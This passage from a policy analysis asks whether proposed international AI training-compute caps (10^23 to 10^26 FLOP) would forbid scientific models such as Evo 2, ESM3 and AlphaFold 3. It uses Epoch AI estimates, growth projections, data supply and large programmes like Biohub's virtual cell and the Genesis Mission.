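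*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023, in which regulation would begin at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. One of them, Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, would reserve development above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and forbid it above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Under that treaty, a model like Evo 2 would be legal, but Arc could not train it alone.

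Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty instead. Developers would undergo audits of their models, security and management above a compute threshold. A network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. A scientific model over the threshold would face paperwork and delay, but would be forbidden only if the auditors found a problem. The disadvantage is that the treaty relies on testing for dangerous abilities, which Scholefield and colleagues call an immature science. MIRI's researchers prefer a fixed cap because a test can reveal a dangerous model only after someone has trained it.

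### Is the cap too low?

A reader of MIRI's explanation of the thresholds on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the cap was far below the levels in existing law, 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California. The reader warned that governments that don't consider such models risky enough to regulate might dismiss a proposal to ban them. The reader supported the proposal and suspected that lawmakers had chosen their numbers for political reasons. Someone apparently writing for the researchers agreed in a reply and said that they had concentrated on the safety analysis.

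The reply is reasonable for general-purpose AI. If nobody knows where the danger begins, the higher thresholds in current laws are only weak evidence that it begins above 10^24 FLOP. But those laws mostly impose duties on developers, and a low threshold does much more damage when it bans training altogether. MIRI acknowledges that a cap set too low "would leave a huge amount of value on the table".

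The safety analysis also concerns models that might learn to do AI research or outwit people. A model trained only on DNA or weather data is very unlikely to do either. Exempting such models would barely weaken the treaty, because inspectors who already had access to the code and data could check that a supposed genomics run wasn't training a chatbot.

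## Which scientific models each cap would spare

A cap needs an exemption for science only if it would otherwise forbid scientific models. The table below lists 18 models trained for scientific work, in order of training compute, and shows how far each is above or below four possible caps. A cap would have forbidden any model marked "above".

A "stated" figure comes from the model's developers, a "counted" figure from the design method and a "hardware" figure from the hardware method. An "inferred" figure depends on a comparison with another model. Where both a count and a hardware estimate exist, the table uses the count, which Epoch AI also prefers in its database.

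| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Against 10^23 | Against 10^24 | Against 10^25 | Against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold All-Atom | 2.6 × 10^20 | Hardware | 390 below | 3,900 below | 39,000 below | 390,000 below |
| GraphCast | 1.1 × 10^21 | Counted | 91 below | 910 below | 9,100 below | 91,000 below |
| GenCast | 1.9 × 10^21 | Hardware | 53 below | 530 below | 5,300 below | 53,000 below |
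| AlphaFold 2 | 3.0 × 10^21 | Hardware | 33 below | 330 below | 3,300 below | 33,000 below |
| RFdiffusion3 | about 3 × 10^21 | Hardware | 33 below | 330 below | 3,300 below | 33,000 below |
| Aurora | 9.4 × 10^21 | Counted | 11 below | 110 below | 1,100 below | 11,000 below |
| ESM2 3B | 1.8 × 10^22 | Stated | 5.6 below | 56 below | 560 below | 5,600 below |
| UMA, large | 2.1 × 10^22 | Counted | 4.8 below | 48 below | 480 below | 4,800 below |
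| ESM2 15B | about 4 × 10^22 | Inferred | 2.5 below | 25 below | 250 below | 2,500 below |
| AlphaFold 3 | 4.1 × 10^22 | Hardware | 2.4 below | 24 below | 240 below | 2,400 below |
| OpenFold3-preview2 | 9.2 × 10^22 | Hardware | 1.1 below | 11 below | 110 below | 1,100 below |
| Evo 2 7B | 9.8 × 10^22 | Counted | 1.02 below | 10 below | 100 below | 1,000 below |
| ESMC 6B | 2.37 × 10^23 | Stated | 2.4 above | 4.2 below | 42 below | 420 below |
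| ESMFold2 | about 2.8 × 10^23 | Inferred | 2.8 above | 3.6 below | 36 below | 360 below |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6.0 × 10^23 | Counted | 6 above | 1.7 below | 17 below | 170 below |
| ESM3, largest | 1.07 × 10^24 | Stated | 10.7 above | 1.07 above | 9.3 below | 93 below |
| EDEN-28B | 1.95 × 10^24 | Stated | 19.5 above | 1.95 above | 5.1 below | 51 below |
| Evo 2 40B | 2.25 × 10^24 | Stated | 22.5 above | 2.25 above | 4.4 below | 44 below |

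A cap of 10^25 FLOP or higher would have allowed all 18 models. A cap of 10^24 would have forbidden Evo 2, EDEN-28B and ESM3, which exceeds it by 7 per cent. A cap of 10^23 would have forbidden six, and two more are within about 10 per cent of it.

All six models above 10^23 are protein or DNA language models, or depend on one. Most of the models that specialise in protein structure, weather or materials used much less compute. Epoch AI found a similar gap across its database, where the top protein language models used about ten times as much training compute as the top specialised protein models.

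The choice of method matters for two models because their higher hardware estimates would put UMA right at the 10^23 FLOP cap and xTrimoPGLM-100B right at the 10^24 FLOP cap.

### How much of the field the table covers

Eighteen models are a small sample, and most are in the table because they are well known. Epoch AI collected 361 models for its study of trends in biological AI and had compute estimates for 163 of them, or 45 per cent. Its 2026 report covers 1,196 models, but it had training compute for only a small subset. The reported values range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. An A100 at 30 per cent utilisation performs 10^17 FLOP in about 18 minutes.

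Many of the gaps exist because researchers leave out the details needed for an estimate. In June 2025, Epoch AI had the type of chip for 47 per cent of the models in its database, the number of chips for 40 per cent, the training time for 22 per cent and a utilisation figure for none.

The method behind the 2026 report left more gaps in the compute data. Epoch AI used a language model to extract information from the papers and instructed it to record training compute only if a paper gave a total in FLOP. If a paper gave only the number of chips and the days of training, the database would have no total for it unless a researcher added one by hand. Epoch AI individually reviewed only 72 of the 1,196 models.

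The models without estimates are probably small. Epoch AI thinks it probably hasn't missed models far above the trend, because expensive models attract attention. Villalobos and Atanasov, who announced an expansion of the database in 2025, prioritized recent models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact. The database is therefore a poor guide to the average model but a better guide to the largest ones, which matter most for a cap.

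Universities develop most of the published models, and few university laboratories could reach these caps with their own chips. A laboratory with 16 H100s would need about eight months to reach even 10^23 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation. Small models are also unlikely to reach the caps. A standard transformer with one billion parameters would have to process about 170 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP, equal to 19 passes through Evo 2's entire dataset.

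DNABERT, an early DNA model, is probably closer to the typical scientific model than Evo 2 is. Training took about 25 days on eight consumer graphics cards. Epoch AI estimates the training compute at 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP based on the hardware and 8.1 × 10^19 FLOP based on the model's design. Both estimates are about a thousandth of the lowest cap in the table.

Unpublished company models are the main exception. Epoch AI says it has limited insight into the models that biotech and pharmaceutical companies develop in-house. These companies may have private data to train on. A large one could afford even a training run of 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $19 million at $2 per H100-hour and 30 per cent utilisation.

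Start-ups have a reason to publicise their largest runs. EvolutionaryScale said that ESM3 probably used "the most compute ever applied to training a biological model", and Basecamp Research described EDEN as "comparable in scale to GPT-4 class models", although GPT-4 is usually thought to have used about ten times as much compute. A drug company that trains a model for its own chemists gains little from publicising it, so the lack of a published figure is weak evidence that the model is small.

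The evidence is also thinner outside biology. Epoch AI's biology database covers only models trained on biological data, so it leaves out weather models such as GraphCast and Aurora. *Biological AI models* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses a separate dataset of 480 models, also all biological. Weather and climate researchers can sometimes use national supercomputers, as ORBIT's developers did, so the limits on a university laboratory's own chips don't always apply to them.

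### Whether a cap alone would be enough

The argument that a compute cap would leave scientific AI untouched, with no exemption, has four premises:

1. The estimates are accurate enough that none of the known models really exceeds the cap.
2. No unpublished scientific model exceeds it.
3. A scientific model's total does not include the compute used to train a general-purpose base model.
4. The cap stays where it was set.

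The first premise is very likely to hold for a cap of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades and expects them to be within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the true value, depending on the grade, about 90 per cent of the time. Even if Evo 2's total were 31 times the published figure, it would be 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still below the cap. The second premise is almost as likely to hold, because a secret run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $190 million in chip time alone. On the fourth premise, a cap that fell to a third of its level each year to keep pace with better algorithms would take about three and a half years to reach Evo 2's level.

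The third premise is the weakest at both 10^26 and 10^25. If the base model's training compute counted, a scientific model fine-tuned from one of the very largest language models would exceed the 10^26 cap before its scientific training began. At 10^25, the problem would extend to models that anyone can download. Llama 3.1 405B already exceeds that cap, so even a few hours of fine-tuning it on chemistry papers would produce a forbidden model. Intern-S1-Pro would remain legal, but its cumulative total is closer to the cap than Evo 2's.

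Whether a cap counts the compute used to train a pretrained base model depends on how legislators write the rule. Epoch AI includes that compute in its database totals, so a government that copied its method would count it.

If the base model doesn't count, the fourth premise is the weakest at 10^25, because a cap falling threefold a year would reach Evo 2's level after about 16 months. The estimates are still accurate enough at this level. Evo 2's developers published enough detail to estimate its compute to within a factor of 3, and three times the estimate is 6.8 × 10^24, which is below the cap. An unpublished model above 10^25 is possible but would need more than four times as much compute as the largest known run in the field.

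A cap of 10^24 would spare most scientific models, but not all of them. The published totals for Evo 2 and EDEN-28B are about twice the cap, and no plausible error would bring either model below it. AlphaFold 3 and OpenFold3-preview2 would have stayed below the cap even if their chips had run at full speed.

The weaker claim depends mainly on the third premise, because a cap of 10^24 FLOP that included the compute used to train base models would also forbid projects that only lightly fine-tune them, such as C2S-Scale.

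Errors in the estimates are the main weakness of the comparison at the 10^23 FLOP cap. Of the 12 models below that cap, four are within a factor of three of it: ESM2 15B, AlphaFold 3, OpenFold3-preview2 and Evo 2 7B. Mistakes in later papers can also put a model on the wrong side of the cap. *Genolator enables protein function interpretation using a multimodal large language model* describes Evo 2 7B as trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which is the figure for Evo 2 40B. The 7B's developers trained it on 2.4 trillion. With the wrong number, the standard formula gives 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, far above the cap, although the model is just below it.

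A developer would know its own total, so these errors mostly affect outsiders trying to predict what a cap would forbid. The second premise is also weak at this level, because a run of 10^23 FLOP is cheap enough for a company to approve without anyone outside noticing.

### Share of models and share of scientific value

The three models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP amount to 0.25 per cent of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's 2026 report. Even if the true number were ten times as high, the cap would spare more than 97 per cent of biology models. The report also includes general-purpose language models, such as GPT-5.2, that a low cap would forbid but that were not built for science.

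The percentage of models that a cap forbids could understate the loss, because researchers build many small models on a few large ones. A cap that spared 97 per cent of models could still do a lot of damage if everyone else's work depended on the forbidden ones.

Of the 253 models in Epoch AI's data that developers fine-tuned from an existing one, 58 started from ESM2, 15 from ProtBERT, 7 from AlphaFold 2 and 7 from ProtGPT2. These four base models account for 87 of the 253, or about a third. None of the four is likely to have exceeded even 10^23 FLOP in training. The count of 58 combines all sizes of ESM2, so many of those models may have started from a version smaller than the largest. ProtBERT and ProtGPT2 are protein language models with fewer than a billion parameters each, and would have needed to train on more than 16 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP.

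On this evidence, the models that biologists most often build on are not the ones that were trained with the most compute. But the test favors older models. Meta released ESM2 in 2022, and Arc released Evo 2 in February 2025, when some of the developers in the survey had already chosen a base model. Access also affects the count. Brixi and colleagues list the largest versions of ESM3 and xTrimo as closed, so outside researchers could not have fine-tuned them, however useful they were.

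Researchers can also build on a model without fine-tuning it. Genolator, which answers questions about what a protein does, uses representations from two models without retraining either. Its developers chose the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 and a 3-billion-parameter version of ESM2, and ran each on a single chip. A cap of 10^23 would have allowed both models.

The count can be a poor measure of scientific value, as AlphaFold 2 shows. Only seven models in the survey are fine-tuned versions of it, but its predicted structures helped to train ESM3, and it led to a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The lowest cap in the table is 33 times the compute used to train AlphaFold 2.

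However, many people used the 40B version of Evo 2, which a cap of 10^24 would have forbidden. Arc Institute's one-year review, *Evo 2*, reports more than six million requests to the 40B model through one online service, compared with more than two million for the 7B. The difference probably overstates how much researchers prefer the larger model, because the smaller one is easier to run on their own chips. The cap would not have affected Evo 2's training data, which researchers have downloaded more than 48,000 times and could use to train smaller models.

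A cap of 10^23 would have had a larger effect, because it would have forbidden ESMC 6B, which other tools depend on. One is ESMFold2. Another, according to Biohub's *ESMC 6B hf*, describes in plain language the features ESMC has learned. Without ESMC 6B, Biohub would have had to build both on a smaller language model. The cap would still have allowed the 300-million- and 600-million-parameter versions of ESMC, which Biohub recommends for fine-tuning and for use on a laboratory's own computers.

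## Whether scientific models will grow past the limits

A cap of 10^25 FLOP is 4.4 times the compute used to train Evo 2. The training compute of leading language models grows about fourfold a year, so it increases by that factor in little more than a year. If the training compute of the largest scientific models grew as quickly, a cap that allows all of them in late 2026 could forbid some of them by 2028.

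### How fast the largest models have grown

The most careful estimate comes from Epoch AI, which studied protein and DNA language models separately from specialised models such as AlphaFold. In each group it kept only the models that were among the four largest when they came out, which left 18 language models and 17 specialised ones. It fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute over time, allowing the slope to change once.

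Growth slowed in both groups, around May 2021 for the language models and May 2022 for the specialised ones. Since then the largest language models have grown about 3.7 times a year and the largest specialised models about 2.2 times. Both figures have wide ranges, and they change with the number of models included:

| Models kept at each date | Language models, growth a year since the break | Specialised models, growth a year since the break |
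|---|---|---|
| Largest only | 4.0 (2.0 to 7.5) | 2.3 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Largest four | 3.7 (2.0 to 6.0) | 2.2 (1.1 to 7.4) |
| Largest ten | 2.7 (0.7 to 8.3) | 4.3 (0.3 to 22) |

A figure below 1 means that training runs are shrinking, so the data for the ten largest models are not enough to tell whether the trend is up or down.

The slowdown is not certain. Epoch AI compared its trend lines using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra complexity. The lines with a break scored better in both groups. But when Epoch AI repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of its data, the 90 per cent interval for the difference in score included zero in both groups, so a single steady trend could also have produced these data.

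In its 2024 review, Epoch AI had put the growth rate much higher, at 8 to 10 times a year. For that estimate it dropped the smallest 20, 30 or 40 per cent of models in each year and fitted a single exponential curve to the rest, which assumes a constant growth rate. The models dated from 2018 to 2023, and much of that period fell within the boom that Villalobos and Atanasov place between 2017 and 2021. In a three-year forecast, training compute would grow about 730-fold at 9 times a year, but only about 50-fold at 3.7 times a year.

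### Projecting from Evo 2

With steady growth, the time until a model reaches a limit is:

years = ln(limit ÷ current compute) ÷ ln(growth per year)

Evo 2, released in February 2025, was trained with 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP. If training compute grows 3.7-fold a year, the 4.44-fold increase to 10^25 FLOP would take ln(4.44) ÷ ln(3.7), or 1.14 years, until April 2026.

| Growth a year | Reaches 10^25 FLOP | Reaches 10^26 FLOP |
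|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (low end of the range) | Spring 2027 | Mid-2030 |
| 3.7 (central estimate) | April 2026 | January 2028 |
| 6.0 (high end of the range) | December 2025 | Spring 2027 |
| 9 (2024 estimate) | October 2025 | November 2026 |

April 2026 has passed, and Evo 2 still has the highest known training compute of any model built for science. If the highest total had grown 3.7 times a year, it would have reached about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP by late 2026, ten times Evo 2's total. Even at 2.0 times a year, it would have reached 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The second-largest known model, EDEN-28B, came out eleven months after Evo 2 and used slightly less compute.

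The projection missed partly because it started from Evo 2, the known model trained with the most computing power, whereas Epoch AI's trend describes a typical member of the top four. When Evo 2 came out, the four largest known models were Evo 2, ESM3, xTrimoPGLM-100B and ESMC 6B, with a geometric mean of about 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Growing 3.7 times a year, that mean would reach 10^25 FLOP in about February 2027, so on this measure the projected date hasn't arrived.

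But the top four have also grown slowly. EDEN-28B has since replaced ESMC 6B, raising the mean to about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The mean has therefore grown roughly 1.35 times a year since February 2025, which is below the low end of Epoch AI's range.

This is decent evidence that published models are growing more slowly, but weaker evidence about all models. Developers sometimes release a model long after training it, as happened with ESMC 6B, and drug companies may never publish theirs. In its 2026 survey, Epoch AI describes the largest biology training runs as still two orders of magnitude smaller than frontier AI training runs.

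The record for training compute also rises in jumps. A single run of 10^25 FLOP, costing about $19 million in chip time, would put the field back near the central projection. The shortfall therefore delays the projected growth but doesn't rule it out. If growth of 3.7 times a year resumed from Evo 2's level in late 2026, the largest model would reach 10^25 FLOP in about January 2028 and 10^26 in late 2029. If a cap started at 10^26 FLOP and fell to a third of its level each year, the largest model would reach it sooner, after about 19 months.

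Specialised models are much further from the limits. If training compute grows by a factor of 2.2 a year from the conventional estimate for AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it will reach 10^24 FLOP in mid-2028, 10^25 in 2031 and 10^26 in 2034. These central dates are little more than guesses, because the range for the growth rate, 1.1 to 7.4 times a year, puts the date for 10^25 anywhere between early 2027 and the 2080s.

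### New DNA for larger runs

A developer could reach 10^25 FLOP by roughly doubling both Evo 2's size, to 85 billion parameters, and the number of letters it processed, to 19.6 trillion, which is only a little more than two passes through its dataset. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same way would take about 270 billion parameters and 62 trillion letters, or seven passes.

Public databases are growing more slowly than this kind of expansion requires. If developers split extra compute equally between model size and data, increasing compute 3.7 times a year requires 1.9 times as much data each year, an increase of about 90 per cent. According to Epoch AI's 2024 review, the number of sequences in GenBank, the main American DNA archive, rose by 31 per cent between 2022 and 2023. MGnify, a large collection of proteins from metagenomes, grew by 20 per cent, and the archive of measured protein structures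 grew by 6.5 per cent.

A backlog of unused data has made up the difference. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that there were nearly ten times as many protein sequences as the largest training runs had used. The backlog has since shrunk, because ESMC was trained on about 2.8 billion sequences, according to Biohub. That is 40 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the total.

In March 2026, the British company behind EDEN-28B, Basecamp Research (2026), announced the Trillion Gene Atlas. The project aims to collect DNA from more than 100 million species and expand known genetic diversity 100-fold. Its partners include the sequencing companies Ultima Genomics and PacBio, the AI company Anthropic, and NVIDIA. Basecamp expects to do more than 20 years' worth of data processing in under two years, which would mean finishing by early 2028.

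If it succeeds, data will no longer keep a DNA model below any of the limits. Basecamp's existing database holds about 10 billion newly discovered genes and, according to R&D World, more than 10 trillion letters, or about 1,000 letters per gene. A trillion genes at that length would come to 10^15 letters. One pass through them with a model the size of EDEN-28B would take:

6 × (2.8 × 10^10) × 10^15 = 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP

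This would cost more than $300 million on H100s at 30 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Basecamp would more likely train on a selection of the data, because related species share much of their DNA and a model gains little from near-copies.

The Atlas is a plan, and Basecamp has an interest in making it sound large. The company says its existing database is more than ten times the size of all public resources combined. But Evo 2's developers assembled 8.84 trillion letters of DNA for training, so Basecamp must be counting something other than letters, perhaps distinct genes. The finished training run, EDEN-28B, used the existing database.

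### How much extra compute helps

More data makes a larger training run possible, but a developer also needs a reason to pay for it. ESMC, ESM3 and EDEN all improved fairly steadily with compute, and a study of smaller models measured this relationship more precisely for proteins.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, trained more than 300 models with up to 10.7 billion parameters. Several of the researchers work at BioMap, one of the developers of xTrimoPGLM-100B. The team set seven compute budgets between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP and tried many model sizes at each. At a fixed budget, a larger model trains on less data and a smaller one has less capacity to learn from it, so the error is lowest at a size in between. How that size changes with the budget shows how best to divide additional compute between model size and data.

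Other researchers have run similar tests on different kinds of scientific data. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) covers models that learn from written descriptions of molecules. *Predict before you train* (2026) covers models of jets, the sprays of particles that fly out of collisions in a particle accelerator. The best way to spend ten times as much compute varies widely:

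| Type of model | Best increase in model size | Best increase in data |
|---|---|---|
| Protein, filling in hidden amino acids | 6.0 times | 1.7 times |
| Protein, predicting the next amino acid | 3.8 times | 2.6 times |
| Molecules | 4.9 times | 2.0 times |
| Particle jets | 1.6 times | 6.2 times |

Growth looks feasible for protein models. The formulas of Cheng, Chen and colleagues, extended to 10^25 FLOP, suggest that a model that fills in missing amino acids would have about 1.6 trillion parameters and train on 1.1 trillion amino acids. A model that predicts the next amino acid would have about 360 billion parameters and train on 4.4 trillion. Public databases hold roughly 1.4 trillion amino acids, counting near-copies, which is enough for the first model, while the second would have to train on the full set about three times. But 10^25 FLOP is 10,000 times the largest compute budget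 in the experiments, and the researchers warn that their estimates may not hold beyond 200 billion amino acids.

The gains are also modest. By their formulas, ten times as much compute lowers the error by 7.5 per cent for a model that fills in blanks and by 6 per cent for one that predicts the next amino acid. Each further improvement of that size takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Still, a small drop in error can matter for a hard design problem.

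The chemical models give less support for large runs. Their error follows a curve that flattens towards a floor no amount of compute would remove. The largest run in that study used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of 10^25, so the results don't show where a much larger model would stop improving.

In the particle physics study, the fitted optimal model was more than a hundred times smaller than a common rule for language models would suggest. That rule, one parameter for every 20 tokens, gives about 50 million parameters for the study's dataset, which implies that the dataset has about a billion tokens. By the usual formula, training a model of 500,000 parameters for one pass over that dataset would take about 3 × 10^15 FLOP, or half a minute on an A100 at 30 per cent utilisation. Physicists who follow this result would need vastly more data before a training run near the limits became useful to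 them.

### Biohub's virtual cell

The most expensive biological programme aims to build a "virtual cell", a model that predicts how a living cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change. Biohub made building one a central goal when the EvolutionaryScale team joined. Biohub (2025) also announced a tenfold expansion of its computing, to 10,000 GPUs (the type of chip used for most AI training) by 2028.

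If the chips were as fast as H100s and achieved 30 per cent utilisation, the full cluster would perform about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It would reach 10^24 FLOP in four days, 10^25 in 39 days and 10^26 in about 13 months. The 1,000 or so chips that the announcement implies Biohub had in 2025 would have needed more than a year to reach 10^25. Biohub has not promised to use the whole cluster for one model, and many research teams will presumably share it.

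Most of the money is going into measurements. In April, Biohub (2026) committed $500 million to its Virtual Biology Initiative and said that a predictive model of the cell would need "orders of magnitude more data" than exists. About $400 million is for Biohub's own work, including new microscopes and ways of altering cells, and $100 million is for research elsewhere.

In October the total rose to $1.8 billion, according to Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026). The US Department of Energy pledged more than $500 million over five years, and Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta together pledged $300 million. The total also includes Biohub's $500 million from April and more than $500 million that the US government had already spent on datasets the National Institutes of Health will contribute. The new pledges come to about $800 million, and some of that will pay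 for instruments.

Biohub's largest completed training run whose total compute is known is ESMC 6B, at 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP. If the cell data arrive on schedule, a much larger model will likely follow, but probably not until late in the decade.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up American research with AI. According to *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Department of Energy must build a platform combining its supercomputers, scientific data and "domain-specific foundation models". A foundation model is a large model that others adapt to many tasks.

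By October 2026 the first year's portfolio had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that partners had contributed $2.5 billion in computing and technology. That averages about $8.4 million per project. At the same H100 prices as before, a project that spent its whole share on one training run could reach about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly twice Evo 2's total. Few will do so, because the contributions include more than computing and many projects don't involve training a large model.

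One of the biological projects is OPAL, at Berkeley Lab in California. Its team plans to use automated experiments to produce very large datasets and then build foundation models from them. Its scientists describe existing biological data as highly variable and inconsistently organised, so the team has to run the experiments first.

The department's own model may be more likely to test the limits. Bennet (2026) reports in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* that the department is developing Genesis-Science-1 with the AI company Arcee, and that the wider effort covers biology, materials, energy, fusion and particle physics. In August 2026 the department was still inviting contributions to the model's pre-training. A model for so many fields can learn from scientific writing as well as measurements, so the shortage of laboratory data constrains it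 less. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Llama 3.1 405B, would need only 110 billion active parameters to reach 10^25 FLOP.

A broad scientific model of this kind would also be harder to exempt from a cap than a DNA model, because its training would resemble a chatbot's.

### Reasons growth may stay slow

The virtual cell depends on experiments, which take time no matter how many chips a laboratory has. AlphaGenome 2, Google DeepMind's model of how DNA controls gene activity in different cells, learns from measurements of human and mouse cells. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues note in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that surveys of single cells rarely include enough people to connect genetic differences with gene activity directly. Structure predictors have a similar shortage of data, and weather models have only a few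 decades of good records.

Repeating scarce data helps only up to a point. Cheng, Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 13 passes through a standard set of 15 billion amino acids. When the model learned by filling in blanks, it memorised the training data and did worse on new proteins. When it learned by predicting the next amino acid, it did little better than a model one-twentieth the size. Adding metagenomic sequences solved both problems, which suggests that extra compute is worthwhile only when new data is added too.

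Researchers can also improve a model without a larger run. Cheng, Chen and colleagues used the same amount of computing power as two existing protein models, ESM2 3B and ProGen2-xlarge, to train larger models with a better balance of data and parameters. The new models did better on a range of tasks. Laboratories under a cap could do the same, but those without one could apply the better method to a bigger run, so greater efficiency limits growth in training compute only where money or data is already short.

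CellGemma, Google's successor to C2S-Scale, shows how much design can contribute. It has about one-sixth as many parameters as C2S-Scale 27B and runs on a single workstation chip. The paper *CellGemma* credits changes such as giving each of nearly 20,000 human genes its own token and training the model to predict only the genes that respond differently from the average. The model captured nearly 50 per cent more of the real biological signal than a simple statistical average, a baseline that earlier models had struggled to beat.

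CellGemma is smaller than the older C2S-Scale, but its scientific training may have taken more compute. It was trained on 564 million cell states, about ten times as many cells as C2S-Scale. If each took 1,000 tokens, as in the higher estimate for C2S-Scale, one pass would take 6 × (4.5 × 10^9) × (5.64 × 10^11), or 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, compared with 9.2 × 10^21 for C2S-Scale. Both are far below a cap of 10^24 FLOP if the base model's training doesn't count.

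*AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological security, reports that tools built for one purpose still outperform large biological foundation models on specific tasks. The large models have particular trouble with viral mutations and with cases unlike their training data. A drug company would often do better with a specialised tool that costs a few thousand dollars to train than with a $19 million training run.

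The slow growth since Evo 2 fits these constraints better than it fits the forces for growth. The plans could speed up growth, but the major ones need several years of measurement before they can supply data for a training run, and none includes a public commitment to a run of 10^25 FLOP. The main exception is a broad model such as Genesis-Science-1, because it could reach that level by training mostly on text.

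### Computation after training

Some of the growth in scientific AI will not appear in training totals, because a laboratory can run an existing model many more times and keep the best results instead of training a larger one. AlphaFold 3's results for antibodies improved this way, with up to 1,000 attempts at each. Latent Space's *ESM*, a podcast page about Biohub's models, describes similar evidence for ESMFold2 in designs for five targets in cancer and immunology.

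Biohub has also used its models to build an atlas of 6.8 billion proteins, with predicted structures for 1.1 billion of them. Training ESMFold2, including the language model, took an estimated total of about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Divided among 1.1 billion structures, that is 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP each, or just under a second of computation on an H100 at 30 per cent utilisation. If the average prediction took longer than that, making the atlas used more computation than training the model.

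Other large searches use very little computing power. Google ran more than a million simulations with CellGemma to find drugs and genes that might make tumours easier for immune cells to attack. Even at 10,000 tokens per simulation, the total would be 9 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the estimated computing power used for the model's scientific training.

A cap on training would give laboratories a reason to shift their spending towards this kind of work, and for some problems they would lose little. Repeated attempts help most when a model sometimes finds a good answer and the laboratory can reliably recognise it. If the model has never learned the relevant biology, they help much less, and a larger training run or new data would matter more.
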